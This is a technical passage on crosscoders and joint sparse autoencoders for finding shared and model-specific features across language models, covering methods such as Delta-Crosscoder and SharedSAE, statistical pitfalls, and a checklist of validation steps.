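where $z_\Delta$ is the code with all shared features set to zero. Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary for non-shared features and add text written by each of the two models, which makes the differences between them larger. They tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking. A method succeeded if it found a feature that matched the quirk and that changed the model's behaviour when used for steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, designated shared features on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. (For one of these, the paper gives both numbers.)

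A null test compared a model with an identical copy of itself. All relative decoder norms for the non-shared features lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce spurious differences. But this test is easy to pass, because both decoders have to reconstruct exactly the same activations and the difference in the extra loss is always zero. A harder test would compare a base model with a version fine-tuned on ordinary text, since the activations would differ but there would be no quirk to find.

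### A specific feature can still work in the other model

In one of these tests, the fine-tuned model's outputs endorsed the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, while the base model's outputs rejected it. When Kassem and colleagues steered the base model along the recovered direction, its outputs endorsed the claim too. Fine-tuning may therefore have strengthened a direction that could already affect the base model's outputs. Calling the feature "specific to the fine-tuned model" would be misleading if this means that the base model can't use it.

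Decoder length measures how much a feature contributes to a model's activations, which is different from how much the model relies on it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore propose a causal score. For two stages of training, they estimate how much setting the feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct word, and compute

$$\frac{\lvert \mathrm{IE}_2 \rvert}{\lvert \mathrm{IE}_1 \rvert + \lvert \mathrm{IE}_2 \rvert},$$

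where $\mathrm{IE}_1$ and $\mathrm{IE}_2$ are the estimated effects. The three-stage version gives each stage its share of the total. In Pythia-1B, a feature that detects "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. It mattered for subject–verb agreement early and late, but hardly in between. The score ignores signs, so a feature that helps at one stage and does equal harm at the other also gets 0.5.

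### Specific features that look shared

A crosscoder computes one code from all the models' activations, so the code doesn't show which model made a feature active. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* when they compared a student model before and after a teacher had trained it. The student's activations differed by only 7–12% of their length. When the activations are this similar, the data determine the sum of the two encoders but hardly constrain their difference.

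Suppose both versions of the student have an activation of 1. Encoder weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a code of 1, and so do weights of 3 and −2. If a researcher sets one input to zero to read the other version alone, the first pair of weights gives 0.5 for each version. The second pair gives 3 for one version and 0 for the other, because the ReLU turns −2 into 0. The researcher could therefore conclude that both versions use the feature or that only one does, depending on which weights the crosscoder learned.

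Yu and colleagues solve this by feeding the same version's activations into both student inputs, so that only the sum of the encoders matters. With this method, they found that in one of three experiments a feature for the word "Wait" was active 35% less often after training. The feature's decoder directions before and after training were nearly the same, so comparing them would hardly have revealed this change.

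Joint selection also inflates correlations. Suppose a crosscoder-like method selects a feature for two models at once, on 1% of tokens. When the feature is active, its strength in each model has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two strengths are independent. Over all tokens, including those where both values are 0, the correlation is

$$\frac{0.01 - 0.01^2}{0.01 \times 1.25 - 0.01^2} = \frac{0.0099}{0.0124} = 0.80.$$

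The strengths have nothing to do with each other, and the high correlation comes entirely from the common selection.

### Letting each model select alone

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE, published in September 2026, to avoid this problem. Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which computes a vector $a_m$ of non-negative activations for 32,768 common features. In half of the training steps, all models jointly select the 128 features with the largest values of

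$$\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}.$$

The division prevents the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice. In the other half, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all the models. Each model keeps its own activation strengths, and its code must reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

After training, each model selects its 128 features without the others. If two models still choose the same features with correlated strengths, the common selection can't be the reason. Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with three other joint methods:

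- Universal sparse autoencoders (USAE) use one randomly chosen model to encode each batch, and all the models decode it.
- SPARC gives each model an encoder and selects features jointly by adding up the codes. It rescales every input to length 1, so the original magnitudes are lost.
- A crosscoder computes a single code from all four models.

| Method | Variance explained | Correlation, joint selection | Correlation, each model selecting alone |
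|---|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | 0.831 | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| USAE | 0.760 | – | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – | – |

The variance explained is averaged over the four models. For SharedSAE and SPARC, it is measured when each model selects features on its own. SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders do, and its median correlation is 1.8 times theirs. The crosscoder's average is low mainly because it explained only 0.23 of the variance for Gemma-3, compared with 0.68 or more for each of the other models.

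With joint selection, SPARC's features appear to agree better across models than SharedSAE's, but their median correlation falls to zero when each model selects features separately. The disagreement is smaller than that median implies. On a given token, the four models' separate selections still have 49 of 128 features in common under SPARC, compared with 59 under SharedSAE. Gemma-3 uses only 7,719 of SPARC's features, while OLMo-2 uses 31,097. Correlations are between 0.74 and 0.77 on the core features that Gemma-3 also uses. The rest are mostly rare features on which the other three models disagree, and there are enough of them to make the median zero.

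For these correlations, SPARC and USAE also trained for fewer passes through the data (8 and 32) than SharedSAE (62). SPARC and USAE both reconstructed activations better after 64 passes, so their agreement might have improved too.

The danger of joint selection is especially clear when a new model is added. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of layer in place of most ordinary attention layers. When features were selected jointly with the original models, the new model's reconstructions were as good as if it had been part of the training from the start. When features were selected using the new model alone, its reconstructions explained 78% of the variance if training had included this kind of selection, but only 35% if it hadn't.

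### How much of the agreement comes from training

Selecting features separately for each model removes one artificial source of agreement, but the training loss is another. SharedSAE trains each model's code to reconstruct the others, which directly rewards correlated features. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing this part of the loss lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Agreement was about the same on Wikipedia articles, which were not in the dictionary's training data. This suggests that the features can be read from each model's activations beyond the training text. It does not show that each model would have organised its activations this way without a dictionary trained for agreement.

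Chance explains some of Ognev and colleagues' results but not others. When they shuffled the features among others of similar frequency, the correlation fell to about 0 and the models had about 3 of 128 selected features in common. But the effective number of models that use a feature fell only from 3.88 to 3.65 out of 4. All models use even unrelated features about equally if the features have similar frequencies, so balanced use is weak evidence of a common meaning.

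The most convincing functional result comes from moving a code between models. The first model alone selected the features, the second model's decoder turned the code into activations, and the second model continued from there. This recovered 92–96% of the gap in next-token loss between a baseline with constant activations and normal performance, compared with 95–97% when the second model used its own code. The full predictions changed more than the loss did, with their KL divergence from the normal predictions roughly doubling. Scores for how features relate to inputs and outputs also correlated only moderately across models, at 0.52 and 0.48.

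### Comparing different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken applied crosscoders to models from different families. When comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, the dedicated design found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen feature and labelled it as less exclusive to Qwen. In another comparison, the dedicated design found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that makes the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

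To check exclusivity, they used a separately fitted linear map to carry each feature's direction into the other model. They then steered both models and asked a language model to compare the responses. The judge more often rated the responses as completely different when the features came from the dedicated groups. The map is a useful independent check, but a transfer may fail because of the map itself, since even sentiment directions lost part of their effect when fitted maps carried them between models.

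Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared an ordinary dense language model with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Both models were small and trained from scratch. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity of almost zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share.

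The cosine between a feature's directions in two independently trained models can't show whether the models share that feature. Independent training gives the models unrelated axes, so even a perfectly shared feature would normally have a cosine near zero. Cosines are meaningful between a base model and its fine-tuned version because both begin with the same axes. Designated shared features are also a questionable remedy here, since they use a single direction for both models and so require the axes to match. The unrelated axes may be one reason the penalty settings from earlier fine-tuning studies worked badly.

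The final crosscoder had 3,226 features classed as specific to the ordinary network, 910 as specific to the mixture of experts and 18,940 as shared. The cut-offs were generous, since a feature counted as specific to one model even if its direction in the other was up to 60% as long. The difference between the two models may be real, but many of the "specific" features could be shared features with unequal strengths.

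### Training on shuffled data

In most crosscoder studies, the models process the same text. In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) instead used a single language model and trained crosscoders on groups of sentences from parliamentary speeches, with one sentence from each of five languages. The sentences in a group had the same length but were not translations of each other. The crosscoder still left only 4% of the variance unexplained, and changes in its features correlated much more strongly with measured changes in language use than those of a pooled sparse autoencoder did (0.72 compared with 0.28).

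A crosscoder can reconstruct unrelated sentences well because it can store information about each sentence in different features. A shared feature number therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature means the same thing in English and German. Bhatia and colleagues used shuffled labels as a control for the classifiers that assign features to grammar or meaning, but this control doesn't test whether a feature corresponds across languages.

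Training a second crosscoder on shuffled data tests the correspondence directly. Two kinds of shuffle answer different questions:

1. To test for false sharing, shuffle which input in one model goes with which in the other, and train again. There is now no real correspondence, so features that still have balanced decoder lengths show how many "shared" features the method produces by itself.
2. To test for false specificity, keep the pairs but randomly swap which member goes into which input of the crosscoder. Both inputs now receive the same mixture, so neither should have more specific features than the other. One-sided features may still appear, in roughly equal numbers on both sides.

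Swapping requires common axes, so it suits comparisons between languages within one model, or between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but not between two independently trained models. For independently trained models, comparing two training runs of the same model can show how many features are specific to one run when the design and data are the same.

### When a joint dictionary is unique

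The uniqueness theorem for a single sparse dictionary also applies to a crosscoder. If we join the two models' activations into one long vector $(x_A, x_B)$ and stack each feature's two directions the same way, the crosscoder's decoders form an ordinary dictionary. Under the theorem's conditions, which include exact reconstruction, that dictionary is unique up to order and scale. The relative decoder norm is also unique, because both halves of a stacked direction share the same scale, which cancels.

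A second model can resolve ambiguities left by the first. In the earlier example, the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gave three codes for the point $(2, 1)$. Suppose model B represents the same three features with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$.

| Code | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 0, 1.41) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
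| (0, −1, 2.83) | (2, 1) | (2, −3) |

Model A's activations fit all three codes, but B's activations single out one. This advantage disappears when A has to select features alone.

The theorem also assumes that each feature has exactly the same strength in both models, up to a constant factor. If the strengths only correlate, reconstruction isn't exact and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem is about the decoders, so it doesn't determine which encoder belongs to which model. In the student example, if the two versions were identical, infinitely many pairs of encoders would give the same codes.

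Simulations give some further support. Ognev and colleagues planted 512 concepts in three artificial models of different widths, and a joint dictionary recovered them just as well as separate dictionaries that were matched afterwards. Real activations may violate the assumptions these simulations make.

### What joint training hides

A joint dictionary uses the same random initialization for all the models. If a feature depends on that initialization, it appears in every model and looks shared, although another run might not contain it. With separate dictionaries, this instability would show up as a poor match between them.

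If 90% of the features in a joint dictionary look shared, but only half of all its features reappear in a second run, then only 40–50% are both shared and repeatable. Good reconstruction across seeds is only weak evidence that the features reappear. Ognev and colleagues report such evidence for SharedSAE, whose variance explained differed by at most 0.003 per model across three seeds. Bayazit and colleagues likewise report good reconstruction for three seeds.

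Joint training can favour, among many equally good dictionaries, one that works for all the models, which separate training can't do. The SharedSAE correlation between different models is 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.77 between separately trained dictionaries for one model. But the joint features all come from one training run, while the separate dictionaries come from two, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that four different models resemble each other more than a model resembles itself.

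### Checks before calling a feature shared

1. Bring the activations of all models to a common scale and check that the paired inputs contain the same text. Keep some text for testing.

2. Train the joint dictionary at least three times with different seeds. Match the stacked directions between runs and continue only with features that return.

3. Compute the relative decoder norms. If a feature looks specific, hold its activations fixed and refit its length in the other model without a penalty. In the example with lengths 1 and 0.2, this recovers the missing 0.2.

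4. Let each model select features alone on the test text. Report the correlation between activations and the overlap between selections, and compare both with shuffled features of similar frequency. A standard crosscoder may need retraining for this, because its encoders learned to work together.

5. Train separate dictionaries and look for the feature in each model. A match is strong evidence because neither dictionary has learned from the other model. A failure is weaker evidence, since the feature may also be missing from a second dictionary for the same model.

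6. Train a control on shuffled pairs and count how many features still look shared.

7. Before calling a feature specific, use more text and look at the encoder's response before selection. In SharedSAE, 1,397 features seemed specific to one model on 20,000 tokens, but only 305 of them still did on 100,000. Many of the others turned out to be shared or too rare to classify. When Ognev and colleagues examined the 66 least correlated candidates on the larger sample without any selection, only 24 responded in just one model.

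8. Remove or strengthen the feature in each model separately and compare the effects on the output. If only the activations agree, claim that both models represent the feature, not that they use it in the same way.
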